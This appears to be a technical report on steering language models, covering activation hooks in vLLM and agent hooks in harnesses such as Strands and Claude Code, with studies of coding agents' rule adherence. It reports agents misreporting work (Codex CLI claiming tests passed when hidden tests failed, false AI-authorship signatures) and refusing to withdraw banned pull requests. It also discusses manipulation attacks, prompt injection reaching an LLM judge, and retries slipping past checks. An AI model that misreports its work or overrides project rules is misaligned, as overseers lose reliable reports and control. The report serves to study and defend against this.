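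The format recipe of Stolfo and colleagues could make the opposite error. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a target of 5, the full state already projects to 5 and needs no edit. The hidden state alone projects to only 0.6, so the hook would add 4.4 and raise the full state's projection to 9.4.

Writing the result back can also go wrong. If the hook puts the full state into the first tensor and leaves the second unchanged, the next layer receives (3, 4) + (2, 4) = (5, 8), which counts the residual twice.

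Layers in a mixture-of-experts model contain many small networks, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Vitenko's hook edits the state after this addition. A hook on a single expert would miss every token the router sent elsewhere, and a token that the router sent to that expert with a weight of 0.7 would get only 70 percent of the intended push.

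### How vLLM Hook works

IBM began vLLM Hook after David Cox, a vice president at IBM Research, pointed out in June 2025 that serving engines don't support everything researchers can do in PyTorch. vLLM has since gained a way to read hidden states, but not to edit them. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that most deployments don't need these states, so the feature must not slow down ordinary requests. The states are also large. For an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the states from four layers take up 268 megabytes for an 8,000-token text.

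Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe the version that IBM released in November 2026. It has three parts:

- The configuration file names the model and says what to read or edit. For steering, it gives the method, the strength, the layers and the location of the vector.
- The worker runs inside vLLM and does the reading or editing. IBM supplies one worker that captures hidden states, one that captures the queries and keys behind the attention weights, and one that steers.
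- The analyzer is optional and computes something from the captured states, such as a score for the risk that a prompt contains an attack. Steering doesn't need one.

The developer has to find the vector and the best layer beforehand, outside vLLM. The configuration file then passes those choices to the engine and applies only to the model and task they were made for.

The worker now builds its operation into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default, which is the main change from the first version. Developers can still attach ordinary PyTorch hooks, but these run only in eager mode. To capture states, the worker preallocates fixed areas of GPU memory and tracks which request each state belongs to, which fits NVIDIA's advice.

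A request can override the method, strength, layers and vector set in the configuration file. The shop could therefore run one copy of its model and steer towards JSON only when another program will read the reply, leaving customer conversations unsteered.

IBM's steering demonstration uses the method of Stolfo and colleagues. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), which presents the first version, also lists SpotLight, the attention method, among outside contributions. SpotLight isn't one of the three workers in version 1, so a developer who wants to use it there may have to write one.

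### What steering costs

Ko and colleagues say that version 1 slows generation only slightly, but they give no figure. For the first version, Ko and Chen timed a steering demonstration with Phi-3 Mini. It took 25.1 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers, 2.71 seconds in vLLM Hook, and 2.67 seconds in vLLM without steering. Steering therefore added about 1.5 percent to the time in vLLM, though this comes from a single demonstration by the tool's developers.

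Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) published more detailed measurements for EasySteer, another steering tool built on vLLM. It wraps the model's layers as the model loads, and can limit steering to particular tokens or positions and combine several vectors. They tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one A6000 GPU. Their vectors contained only zeros, which kept the replies the same length and isolated the time that the hook itself takes:

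| Tokens per second (share of unsteered speed) | One request, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 (89%) | 9,194 (90%) | 7,244 (96%) |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 (79%) | 8,991 (88%) | 7,074 (94%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 44.4 (66%) | 8,307 (81%) | 6,854 (91%) |

The slowdown is modest in large batches, but a lone request loses up to a third of its speed. The percentage lost would probably be smaller in a bigger model, where each layer takes longer to compute.

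Xu and colleagues also report that EasySteer is 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, two older steering tools. Both run on Hugging Face Transformers, so the comparison mostly measures vLLM's speed advantage, especially with large batches. For single requests, EasySteer was only 1.6 to 2 times as fast.

The evidence on speed across several GPUs is much weaker. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) reports average speeds of 17 to 28.5 tokens per second for five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, run on four A6000s with the DeepSpeed library instead of vLLM. Its headline 41-fold speedup is for reading states, not steering, and the baseline is the paper's own version of an older tool that repeats the forward pass for each layer. The paper says that steering doesn't reduce throughput, but it doesn't compare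 speeds with and without steering.

Their preprint also looks unfinished. One table's caption still contains the note "Replace dummy values with measured results", and another table gives steering results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The speeds reported in the preprint can't support a comparison with EasySteer.

*vLLM-Lens* gives better evidence that hooks can work at this scale. The plugin ran three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, and finished 371 samples in under four and a half minutes. This test also only read the states. On a 30-billion-parameter model, reading one layer's states for every token made vLLM about 20 percent slower.

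More elaborate steering doesn't have to be slower. *DIAL*, the method that calculates a new edit for each token, was compared in vLLM with classifier-free guidance and with FLAS, which moves each state along a learned path in several small steps. The test used Gemma 2 9B on an H200 GPU, with replies of 128 tokens:

| Throughput, share of unsteered model (%) | 1 request | 32 requests | 128 requests | 256 requests |
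|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 86 | 66 | 47 | 41 |
| FLAS | 85 | 84 | 85 | 86 |
| DIAL | 99 | 96 | 98 | 97 |

With one request, the GPU presumably has enough spare capacity to absorb most of guidance's second forward pass, but with 256 requests each token took 2.4 times as long. DIAL's time per token was within 1 percent of the unsteered model's at every batch size. Its remaining overhead comes mainly from processing the instruction before the reply starts, which delays the first token.

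Steering can change how many tokens the model writes, as well as how quickly it writes each one. The compassion steering mentioned earlier almost tripled the length of replies. In four Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, Vitenko's hook cut the number of tokens by 30 to 35 percent on a set of 400 maths questions. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points.

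### Who uses activation hooks

None of these projects documents a customer-facing service that uses an activation hook. Ko and colleagues call vLLM Hook a "developer kit" and illustrate it with example scripts. The project's repository, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, says it is for developers and researchers. Xu and colleagues describe EasySteer as "production-ready", but their evidence is benchmarks, sample outputs and a web demonstration. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) is a conference system demonstration of another toolkit to which IBM researchers also contributed.

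The UK government plugin is practical for research and auditing. Its announcement mentions work on whether large models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An auditor can accept a 20 percent slowdown more easily than a company that pays for GPUs around the clock.

The closest example to commercial use is Steer, a tool from the financial software company Ramp. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as a playground where users can push a model towards a chosen concept. Ramp first tried Qwen 2.5 7B but found it unstable and moved to Gemma 3 27B. It then tested 1,280 configurations to choose layers and steering strengths. Steer runs on rented cloud GPUs as a demonstration, separate from Ramp's financial products.

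Some companies may steer their models without disclosing it, since a customer who sees only the text couldn't easily tell. But there is no public record of how a steering hook performs over months of real traffic, so a company deploying one would have to collect that evidence itself.

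## What coding agents do with written rules alone

Most developers who use a coding agent can't install an activation hook, and they usually start with an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex CLI. Both agents load the file at the start of every session. An agent hook has to improve on the adherence this file achieves by itself.

### Rules that agents ignore

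*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files with the code that agents then wrote. The study covered 621 versions of these files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) written by Copilot, Claude Code or Codex, all from 268 public projects.

A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, and Voria and colleagues kept the 6,552 that state a concrete action and leave evidence in the changed files. For each of these, another model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of test cases. The researchers accepted a script only if it passed at least two of the tests and a second script largely agreed with it. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions, and 2,053 of those instructions applied to at least one commit.

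On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 percent of the commits it applied to, but they followed 54.4 percent of instructions every time, 8.3 percent some of the time, and 37.3 percent never. A team that finds its agent follows a handful of rules has therefore learned little about whether it follows the rest.

The small number of commits per instruction exaggerates this split. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and 540 instructions had only one, so their rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five commits, 86.2 percent still had a rate of 0 or 100 percent.

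Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that only 67 (71.3 percent) implemented the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which could make the script fail every commit, whatever the agent did. Many scripts also passed a commit when they found nothing relevant to check. Both errors push rates towards the extremes, so the 37.3 percent is only a rough figure.

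On average, agents followed instructions about implementation details 63.6 percent of the time and instructions about testing 49.2 percent of the time. Copilot averaged 66.0 percent, Claude Code 52.2 and Codex 51.2, though their instruction files contained different mixes of rules.

An agent hook could catch many of these failures, because the sample contains only instructions that a script can in principle check. A hook could also check some instructions that Voria and colleagues had to leave out, such as "Run the linter before committing." A linter is a program that looks for errors and poor style, and running it leaves no trace in the changed files. But the harness carries out every command, so a hook on the commit can search the tool ledger for a linter run. However, the faulty scripts suggest that a team using a model to turn its rules into checks should review those checks before a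 hook enforces them.

### Rules that agents follow only some of the time

Agents miss even very simple rules. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Following this rule takes no judgement, and it can't break anything because the computer ignores comments. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used a script to check for the comment in the finished code. The comment never appeared in sessions without an instruction file.

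The experiment tested some common worries about how to write these files:

| What McMillan varied | Levels tested | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0 to 67.7 |
| Position of the rule | Top to bottom of a 250-line file | 61.8 to 67.7 |
| Number of instruction files | One, two or four | 61.7 to 68.2 |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

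None of the differences was statistically significant. The data suggest that length and contradiction have no effect within the range tested, but position and the number of files could still make a difference of up to about six points. A file of several thousand lines might give a different result.

The task mattered much more. Claude Code added the comment to 84.4 percent of functions when it built a button and to 45.1 percent when it reorganised a sidebar.

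These rates are for single functions. In the main comparison, Claude Code left out the comment at least once in 756 of 1,150 sessions. The two short tasks can account for at most 82 of those, so at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three longer tasks, which averaged 15 to 17.5 functions, had a miss. A script that required the comment in every function of a commit would score this rule as almost never followed, which may explain some of the zeros that Voria and colleagues found.

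McMillan also saw signs that adherence fades during a session. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6 percent on average. For example, if the first function has an 80 percent chance of getting the comment (odds of 4 to 1), the eleventh has about a 69 percent chance (odds of 4 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 2.25 to 1).

The actual decline was less regular than this. The odds fell by about 17 percent per function when Claude Code built a dashboard, but showed no overall trend when it built a login system. In sessions with a miss, the median first miss came at the fourth function, which is early for gradual forgetting. McMillan noticed the pattern while exploring the data and hadn't planned to test it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) planned a test of fading with four coding agents, but the result was inconclusive.

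A hook suits the comment rule because it can run after every edit, however long the file is and however many functions the agent has already written. It can then send the model a list of the functions that lack the comment, or insert the comments itself. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat a rule during the session but did not test them.

### Rules that require the agent to stop

Some open-source projects have received so many AI-written contributions that they now ban them or set conditions on them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents follow these rules. For each of 106 reported problems from 49 projects, they gave the agent the report and a copy of the project, including its rules. The agent had to fix the problem and write a pull request, a proposal to add the fix to the project.

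Each problem tested one of four kinds of rule, which required the agent to decline to contribute, leave a step to a human, disclose that an AI did the work, or run certain checks. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all since superseded.

Yang and colleagues first ran the agents unaided. In two other sets of runs, they added either a general reminder or the text of the rule to AGENTS.md, which every agent loaded. They also went back to the unaided runs that had broken a rule and sent the agent one message that named the rule and asked for a correction:

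| Compliance, range over the four agents (%) | Unaided | General reminder | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to contribute | 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 23 |
| Leave a step to a human | 0 | No estimate | No estimate | 0 to 33 |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17 to 40 | 14 to 60 | 20 to 77 | 55 to 97 |
| Run the required checks | 4 to 92 | 8 to 84 | 8 to 92 | 90 to 100 |

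In projects where the agent doesn't load the rule automatically, the unaided agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs. But reading a ban hardly changed what they did. When AGENTS.md quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs and the other three agents never did.

Disclosure improved more. Quoting the rule raised compliance in three of the four agents, for example from 37 to 77 percent in Claude Code, while the general reminder helped only the two Codex models. Only the correction restored the rate of running the required checks. Quoting the rule and the general reminder each raised that rate by no more than four points in any agent, whereas according to the paper's introduction, both restored it.

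Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but not instructions that undo it. The zeros in the first row may also have another cause. The user had asked for a fix, and the ban came from someone else, so an agent could reasonably prepare the fix and let the user decide whether to submit it, but the benchmark counted a prepared pull request as a submission. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs in which a later message quoted the ban and asked it to withdraw. The results on leaving a step to a human are much weaker evidence because each agent had only nine or ten valid runs.

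The correction resembles what an agent hook does when it cancels an action and returns a message. Judging by these results, that is enough to make agents run missing checks and add most missing disclosures. But some of the disclosures were false because GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude. A hook could avoid this by adding the model's name itself, since the harness has that information.

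To enforce a ban, the hook has to block the action, not just send a message. It could deny any command that opens a pull request on a listed project, so the agent's willingness to withdraw would no longer matter. But this protects a project only if the contributor installs the hook. Yang and colleagues therefore advise projects to enforce bans themselves, for example with a bot that closes AI-written pull requests.

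### Rules that are out of date

Higher adherence helps only if the rule is right. Suppose a team used to report a program's progress with print(), which displays text, and has since moved all its code to a logging system. If CLAUDE.md still contains "Use print() for progress messages", an agent that follows the file will write code that doesn't match the rest of the project.

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. Some conventions affected only style, while others affected things like how the program stores amounts of money. Each conflict appeared in both directions across the projects, so an agent's preference for logging, for example, could not decide the result.

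Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. Each feature required four or five choices between the old convention and the current one. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project, included an extra sentence instructing the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

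| Share (%) | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file, without the sentence | 86.4 | 93.9 |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Runs that passed the tests, without the sentence | 100 | 78.8 |
| Runs that passed the tests, with the sentence | 100 | 100 |

Across both agents, the sentence raised agreement with the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. Without it, Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, while Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

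Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, but the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because a clear instruction about which source to prefer would probably change the result under other explanations too.

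The sentence could also do harm in a case that Xu and Wu didn't test. A team that has just decided to move from print to logging may update the file before the code. An agent that followed the sentence would then keep using print, even though the file is right and the code is out of date.

A hook that enforced the outdated file would be worse than the file alone, because it would reject every use of logging, including the few cases in which the agent had correctly followed the code. A hook that ran the project's tests before accepting a change would have caught 17 of Codex CLI's 20 rewrites. The hook would have to use the original tests, as Xu and Wu did, because an agent that rewrites the code can also rewrite the tests to match.

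Hooks can also keep documentation from going stale. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports 118 agent failures logged in a personal repository, almost all within six weeks. Stale documentation was the largest group, with 48. In one case, an agent added a file of task instructions but didn't update the documents that stated how many such files there were. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed the task with Sonnet 5.5, the agent repeated the mistake when there was no automatic check on commits, and adding the check stopped it every time.

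Three other replayed failures didn't recur on Sonnet 5.5, with or without their fixes in place, so a team may be keeping rules and hooks that its current model no longer needs. The evidence is slight, since it comes from one person's repository and three runs per condition.

### Rules that agents apply too literally

A rule can be up to date and still do damage if its wording allows a reading that nobody intended. Dhuri gave four agents a 278-word rules file for financial and healthcare software, and registered the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code before the run. Claude Code worked on 20 small projects and the other agents on 12 or 13 of them. For comparison, the agents also did the tasks with no file and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri scored the finished code with tests that the agents couldn't see:

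| Hidden tests passed (%) | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Codex CLI | 99.0 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.9 |

Codex CLI's drop came from a single rule in the file, which required an idempotency key for any operation that a caller might retry, such as incoming notifications from other services and payment calls. An idempotency key is an identifier that a caller sends with a request so that the program carries it out only once, even if the request arrives twice. This prevents a customer from paying twice after a connection fails.

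Codex CLI applied the rule to operations for which the task hadn't mentioned an idempotency key. When the task was to issue access keys, for example, its program rejected any request without an idempotency key. The hidden tests never send one, so most of them failed. One rule in the file is to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous, which partly supports this reading. Another is to implement exactly what the task specifies, and the other three agents gave that rule more weight. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict between these two rules.

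In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but it had written them using the same interpretation of the rule as it used for the program.

This is a single-author preprint, and Dhuri wrote the rules, the tasks and the hidden tests. Each agent did each task once under each condition, so the experiment can't show how often Codex CLI would read the rule this way. Codex CLI's drop comes from 6 of its 12 projects. Each project had only 5 to 12 hidden tests, so a single misreading could cause most of them to fail. The main planned comparison tested whether the file prevents certain kinds of bug, but the agents produced none of those bugs even without it, so the experiment found a drawback of the file but could not have shown that benefit.

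A hook that required an idempotency key for every such operation could have made the other three agents repeat the mistake. A hook that kept the agent working until its own tests passed would have accepted Codex CLI's code. Catching the error requires a check based on the task itself, like Dhuri's hidden tests, and someone has to write that check for each task.

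## How an agent hook inspects, corrects and stops an action

After writing a check, a team has to decide what happens to an action that fails it. The harness limits the options, and harnesses differ more than their similar terms suggest. Strands Agents is a convenient example because it documents each step separately.

### One tool call, from request to result

In the Python guide's example, an agent can send emails through a tool called send_email. The developer has attached a steering handler, which here is a second model given the rule that emails should be cheerful and positive. A user asks for a frustrated email to Tom, a client who keeps rescheduling important meetings at the last minute.

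1. The model writes a tool call that names send_email and gives the recipient, subject and message. Nothing has gone out yet.
2. The harness announces the event BeforeToolCallEvent, which triggers the hook.
3. Context providers, components that record what the agent does, supply the handler with information. The built-in provider keeps the tool ledger, where it enters this call as pending, along with the time and the inputs.
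4. The handler compares the message with the rule. If the draft is angry, it returns Guide and suggests more cheerful wording.
5. The harness cancels the call and passes the suggestion to the model. In Strands Agents' *Steering [Experimental]*, an earlier version of the guide, this text begins "Tool call cancelled given new guidance".
6. The model writes a new call with a friendlier message, and the check runs again. This time the handler returns Proceed, the harness sends the email, and the provider adds the finishing time, status and result to the ledger.

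If the handler had returned Interrupt at step 4, the agent would have paused until a person responded.

The handler rejects a draft without editing it, and the model has to write a better one. A hook can also raise adherence to one instruction by lowering adherence to another. In this example, the user asked for a frustrated email but the developer's rule required a cheerful one, so Tom receives a message the user didn't ask for.

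### Checking a finished reply

When the model has finished a reply, the hook can only choose Proceed or Guide. Guide adds the correction to the conversation and calls the model again. The shop could use this to reject invalid JSON, or a reply that says "I checked the order" when the ledger contains no look-up. But discarding a reply doesn't undo earlier tool calls, so the hook has to apply a rule about refunds before the refund happens.

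The nearest equivalent in Claude Code is the Stop event, which occurs when the agent finishes responding. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a Stop hook can make Claude continue working. It doesn't withdraw the reply, so the correction comes after the faulty text. This is fine for an instruction like "run the tests before you finish", but less useful when another program expects a single valid JSON reply.

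### Handlers written as code

The TypeScript version of Strands has an email example that needs no second model. Its handler checks the message for "URGENT" or "!!!" and, if either appears, returns a request for a calmer tone. The check takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but it would approve a furious email that contains neither string and reject a polite one about an "URGENT care clinic".

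Code is better suited to checking facts in the call or the ledger, such as an amount, a recipient's domain or the number of earlier attempts. Strands Agents' *Lesson 7* uses code to enforce a stricter version of the shop's refund rule, which also requires the agent to have looked up the customer.

A coded check can take longer if it has to contact another service. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median time of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 calls for a hook that compares each call with a written policy, without using a model. At that speed, checking thirty calls would add about 1.6 seconds to a task.

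A rule enforced in code also holds when someone manipulates the model. Uchibeke offered a $5,000 bounty for manipulating an agent into unauthorised actions. Participants succeeded against the model 74.6 percent of the time under a permissive policy, but failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Uchibeke works for the company behind the hook. The result also gives little indication of how many legitimate actions a restrictive policy would let through, since a policy that blocked everything would have stopped every attack too.

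### Handlers that ask a model

Tone is hard to define in code, so Strands lets developers write such rules in plain English for an LLM judge. The example in the Strands Agents guide for TypeScript gives the judge four rules:

- Every email needs a clear subject line.
- Emails must not use aggressive or unprofessional language.
- If a tool has failed twice in a row, the agent should try something else.
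- A person must confirm any email to an external domain.

Only the rule about language clearly needs a judge. Code would be more reliable than a judge at checking that a subject line exists, counting failures in the ledger and comparing the recipient's domain with a list.

Before each tool call, the judge receives the written rules, the data from the context providers and the pending call, then returns its decision in a fixed format. This requires an extra model call for every tool call, even one that has nothing to do with email. Strands reduces this overhead by caching the part of the prompt that stays the same.

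Strands creates a new judge for each evaluation, so that several agents can use the same handler at once. The judge therefore doesn't receive the reasoning that led the agent to a bad decision. By default, it receives only the ledger, not the conversation. In the email example, its input wouldn't include the user's request for a frustrated message unless the developer added a context provider with that information. The ledger also includes the results of earlier tool calls, so a web page with hidden instructions could influence the judge as well as the agent.

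The judge runs on the agent's own model unless the developer chooses another. If the agent breaks a rule in 10 out of 100 calls and the judge misses one violation in ten, about one violation gets through, provided their errors are unrelated. But if the agent breaks the rule because the model misunderstands the rule, a judge running on the same model may misunderstand it too and approve all ten violations. A fresh context doesn't help, because the misunderstanding comes from the model's weights.

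Claude Code's default judge is the model it uses for background tasks, which can be different from the agent's model. Oracle's *Steering*, a guide to a similar hook in the agent kit Locus, uses the same model as both agent and judge in its example code.

Neither Strands Agents nor Oracle gives an error rate for its judge. Even a fairly accurate judge can cause a lot of unnecessary work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calls break a rule, and the judge catches 90 percent of them but also rejects 2 percent of the good calls. It makes 45 correct rejections and 19 wrong ones, so about 30 percent of its rejections are mistakes. If its errors are independent, it has a 45 percent chance of wrongly rejecting at least one call in a task with thirty good calls. A team can estimate these rates for its own rules by running the judge on past calls whose correct verdicts are already known.

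Some rules depend on evidence that isn't in the pending call. To check them, Claude Code can start a second agent that reads and searches files for up to 50 turns before it gives a verdict. Anthropic calls this an "agent hook", a narrower use of the term than in this report. It labels the feature experimental and, for production, recommends hooks that run ordinary commands.

### Similar terms with different effects

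A developer can't assume that "guide" or "interrupt" has the same effect in another harness:

| | Let the call run | Cancel it and return a reason | Wait for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands, Python steering | Proceed | Guide | Interrupt |
| Strands, TypeScript steering | proceed | guide | confirm |
| Oracle Locus | PROCEED, or GUIDE to add a note | INTERRUPT | None |
| Claude Code, before a tool call | allow | deny | ask |

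In Locus, GUIDE lets the call run and adds a note for the agent to read, while INTERRUPT blocks it and returns a refusal. Oracle's example is a database assistant whose policy allows only read operations, so a request to delete the table of users should lead to INTERRUPT.

The difference matters when a team moves its rules from one kit to another. If the shop's refund handler returns Guide with the message "look up the order first", Strands cancels the refund. Given the same verdict, Locus would let the refund go through and then remind the agent to look up the order.

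Claude Code's "allow" is also stronger than Proceed. If a hook returns no decision, Claude Code follows its normal permission process and may still ask the user. If the hook returns "allow", Claude Code usually doesn't ask. A hook that returns "allow" for every call that passes its checks would therefore remove prompts the user might want. Claude Code has a fourth option, "defer", which ends the turn so that another program can collect an answer and resume later. Claude Code ignores "defer" unless it is running without its interactive interface and the model makes a single tool call in that turn.

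Strands builds its TypeScript steering on a broader system called interventions, which is also available in Python. This system adds Deny, which blocks an operation, and Transform, which changes its content. The Strands Agents guide to interventions, for example, uses Transform to replace US social security numbers in outgoing emails with "[REDACTED]". Claude Code hooks can also rewrite a tool's inputs. When code can make the correction, rewriting the content directly is better than using Guide, because the result doesn't depend on the model getting it right on the next attempt.

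### Where hooks can attach

The interventions system has five attachment points, and Claude Code lists 33 events. Many of Claude Code's events concern things specific to a coding agent, such as a changed configuration file, and some only let a hook record what happened. The main points for steering correspond fairly well:

| Moment | Strands interventions | Claude Code | What a hook can do |
|---|---|---|---|
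| Before the agent starts on a request | before_invocation | UserPromptSubmit | Block the request |
| Before a tool call | before_tool_call | PreToolUse | Block the call, change its inputs or ask a person |
| After a tool call | after_tool_call | PostToolUse | Change the result that the model receives |
| After a reply | after_model_call | Stop | Make the model continue or try again |

Strands runs after_model_call after every model response, including those in the middle of a task, whereas Claude Code's Stop event occurs only when the agent has finished. Claude Code also has an event that occurs when an agent marks a task as complete, and a hook can block the completion until the tests pass.

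Uchibeke lists equivalent points for checking a tool call in other products, including on_tool_start in LangChain, before_tool_call in CrewAI and beforeShellExecution in Cursor. In each case the harness waits for the decision before running the tool. A hook on shell commands wouldn't run when the agent used another kind of tool, however, and even a hook on every tool call can't check everything an approved command goes on to do.

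### Missing entries in the ledger

A correct check can give the wrong verdict if its record of earlier calls is incomplete. By default, the TypeScript ledger keeps only the latest 100 calls. Suppose the agent looks up an order, makes a hundred other calls and then requests the refund. The handler can no longer find the look-up, so it cancels a valid refund. This is a minor problem, because the agent can look up the order again.

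The same gap is more serious for the rule "never refund an order twice". The handler allows a refund if it finds no earlier one in the ledger, so a second refund passes once the first has dropped out. A developer can raise the limit, but a rule like this should check the shop's own payment records, which don't depend on the length of a session.

The Python ledger keeps every call for as long as the handler exists. If the shop reused one handler for several conversations, a look-up from an earlier conversation could satisfy the rule even though the order had since changed. A growing ledger also makes an LLM judge's prompt longer and more expensive.

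A Claude Code hook receives the path to the session's transcript instead of a ledger. Anthropic warns that the transcript can lag behind the conversation, so a refund hook that reads it might miss a recent look-up. It is safer to have a second hook immediately record each successful look-up in a file that the refund hook reads.

A model can also request the look-up and the refund in parallel, so the ledger may show the look-up as pending when the handler checks the refund. The handler should accept only a look-up that has succeeded, because a pending one could still fail.

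### What the model does with a correction

AWS re:Post's *Using Strands Hooks to Deterministically Control Your Agent* shows how an agent responded to hooks in several recorded runs. The agent answers questions about a retailer's data by querying a database. In a run without hooks, it made 12 tool calls and started four queries, two of which were redundant.

A hook then limited the agent to two new queries per request. When the model tried to start a third and a fourth, the hook cancelled both and returned an instruction to use the results of the existing queries. The model presented those results to the user. Another hook limited the agent to four tool calls. The model reached that limit before the query finished, so the user received no answer, only a message explaining this and offering to continue.

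A third hook dealt with permission errors. Without it, the model listed the missing permissions to the user and offered to fix them. The hook gave the model a replacement message with instructions to report a permission problem and not to guess an answer. The agent then stopped after one failed call instead of two, and its reply contained no technical details.

The hook guarantees that the model can't reveal the error message, because the model never receives it. But "do not guess" is still a written instruction, which the model could ignore. AWS re:Post describes only a few individual runs, too few to show how often a model follows such corrections.

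The wording of a correction may also matter. AWS re:Post uses capitals, as in "DO NOT IMPROVISE". Anthropic advises phrasing a hook's added context as plain facts, because text that looks like a system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection. Claude may then show the text to the user instead of acting on it. Added context is limited to 10,000 characters. If a hook returns a longer list of errors, Claude receives a preview of at most 2,000 characters and the location of a file with the rest, which it might not open.

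*GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses hooks to return test results to agents that write software for mobile networks. The system implemented two new features in every run, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed every time. But the GENESIS system also had specialised agents, fixed procedures and a library of technical standards, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hooks contributed.

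The best evidence on getting agents to correct violations is still Yang and colleagues' test of contribution rules. A follow-up message usually led agents to run missing checks but rarely to withdraw a banned contribution. In Strands, this favours Guide for rules that require checks and Deny for rules that ban contributions.

### Retries that don't end

Each Guide leads to another attempt, and the model may repeat its mistake. Strands sets no limit on these retries. Its guide to interventions advises developers to count them and switch to Deny after repeated failures. This works for a tool call, but according to the Strands Agents compatibility table, Deny has no effect after a model response. To end a series of bad replies, a handler can use Transform to replace the last one with a fixed message, such as an apology. But a steering handler in TypeScript can return only Proceed or Guide at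 this point, so it has to either accept a bad reply eventually or keep asking for another.

Claude Code ends the turn after Stop hooks have made the agent continue eight times in a row, even if the hook's condition hasn't been met. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that edits a file between attempts can continue for much longer. An LLM judge on a Stop hook can also let the agent stop sooner if it decides the condition can't be met.

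Retries also give a bad action more chances to pass an unreliable judge. If a judge misses 10 percent of violations at random and the model makes five attempts that all break the rule, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The real figure may be lower, because a judge tends to give similar drafts the same verdict. Still, a low limit on retries saves money and makes the check harder to get past.

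### Handlers that disagree

The shop might have one handler that limits refunds, another that checks tone and a third that removes personal data. Strands runs intervention handlers in the order the developer registered them. If one returns Deny, the harness blocks the action and skips the remaining handlers, so it makes sense to put quick coded checks before an expensive judge. If several return Guide, the harness combines their corrections into one message, according to the guide to interventions. Elsewhere, however, Strands Agents says that Guide also skips the remaining handlers. In that case the model would receive one correction per attempt and might need more attempts, so a developer should test how their version behaves.

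Combining corrections doesn't resolve contradictions between them. If one handler requires a detailed explanation of the delay and another requires a shorter email, the model receives both corrections and may alternate between drafts that each satisfy only one.

The order also matters when a handler changes the content, because later handlers check the changed version but earlier ones have already approved the original. The handler that removes personal data should therefore run before the one that checks the final text.

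Strands's older plugin system has no such rules. If two plugins change the same event, the last change silently replaces the earlier one. Steering handlers in Python are plugins, so two of them might conflict in this way.

Claude Code runs all matching hooks in parallel and applies the strictest decision, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow, so an "allow" from one hook can't override a "deny" from another. Because the hooks run in parallel, a quick check can't prevent a slow or expensive one from running, whereas in Strands it can.

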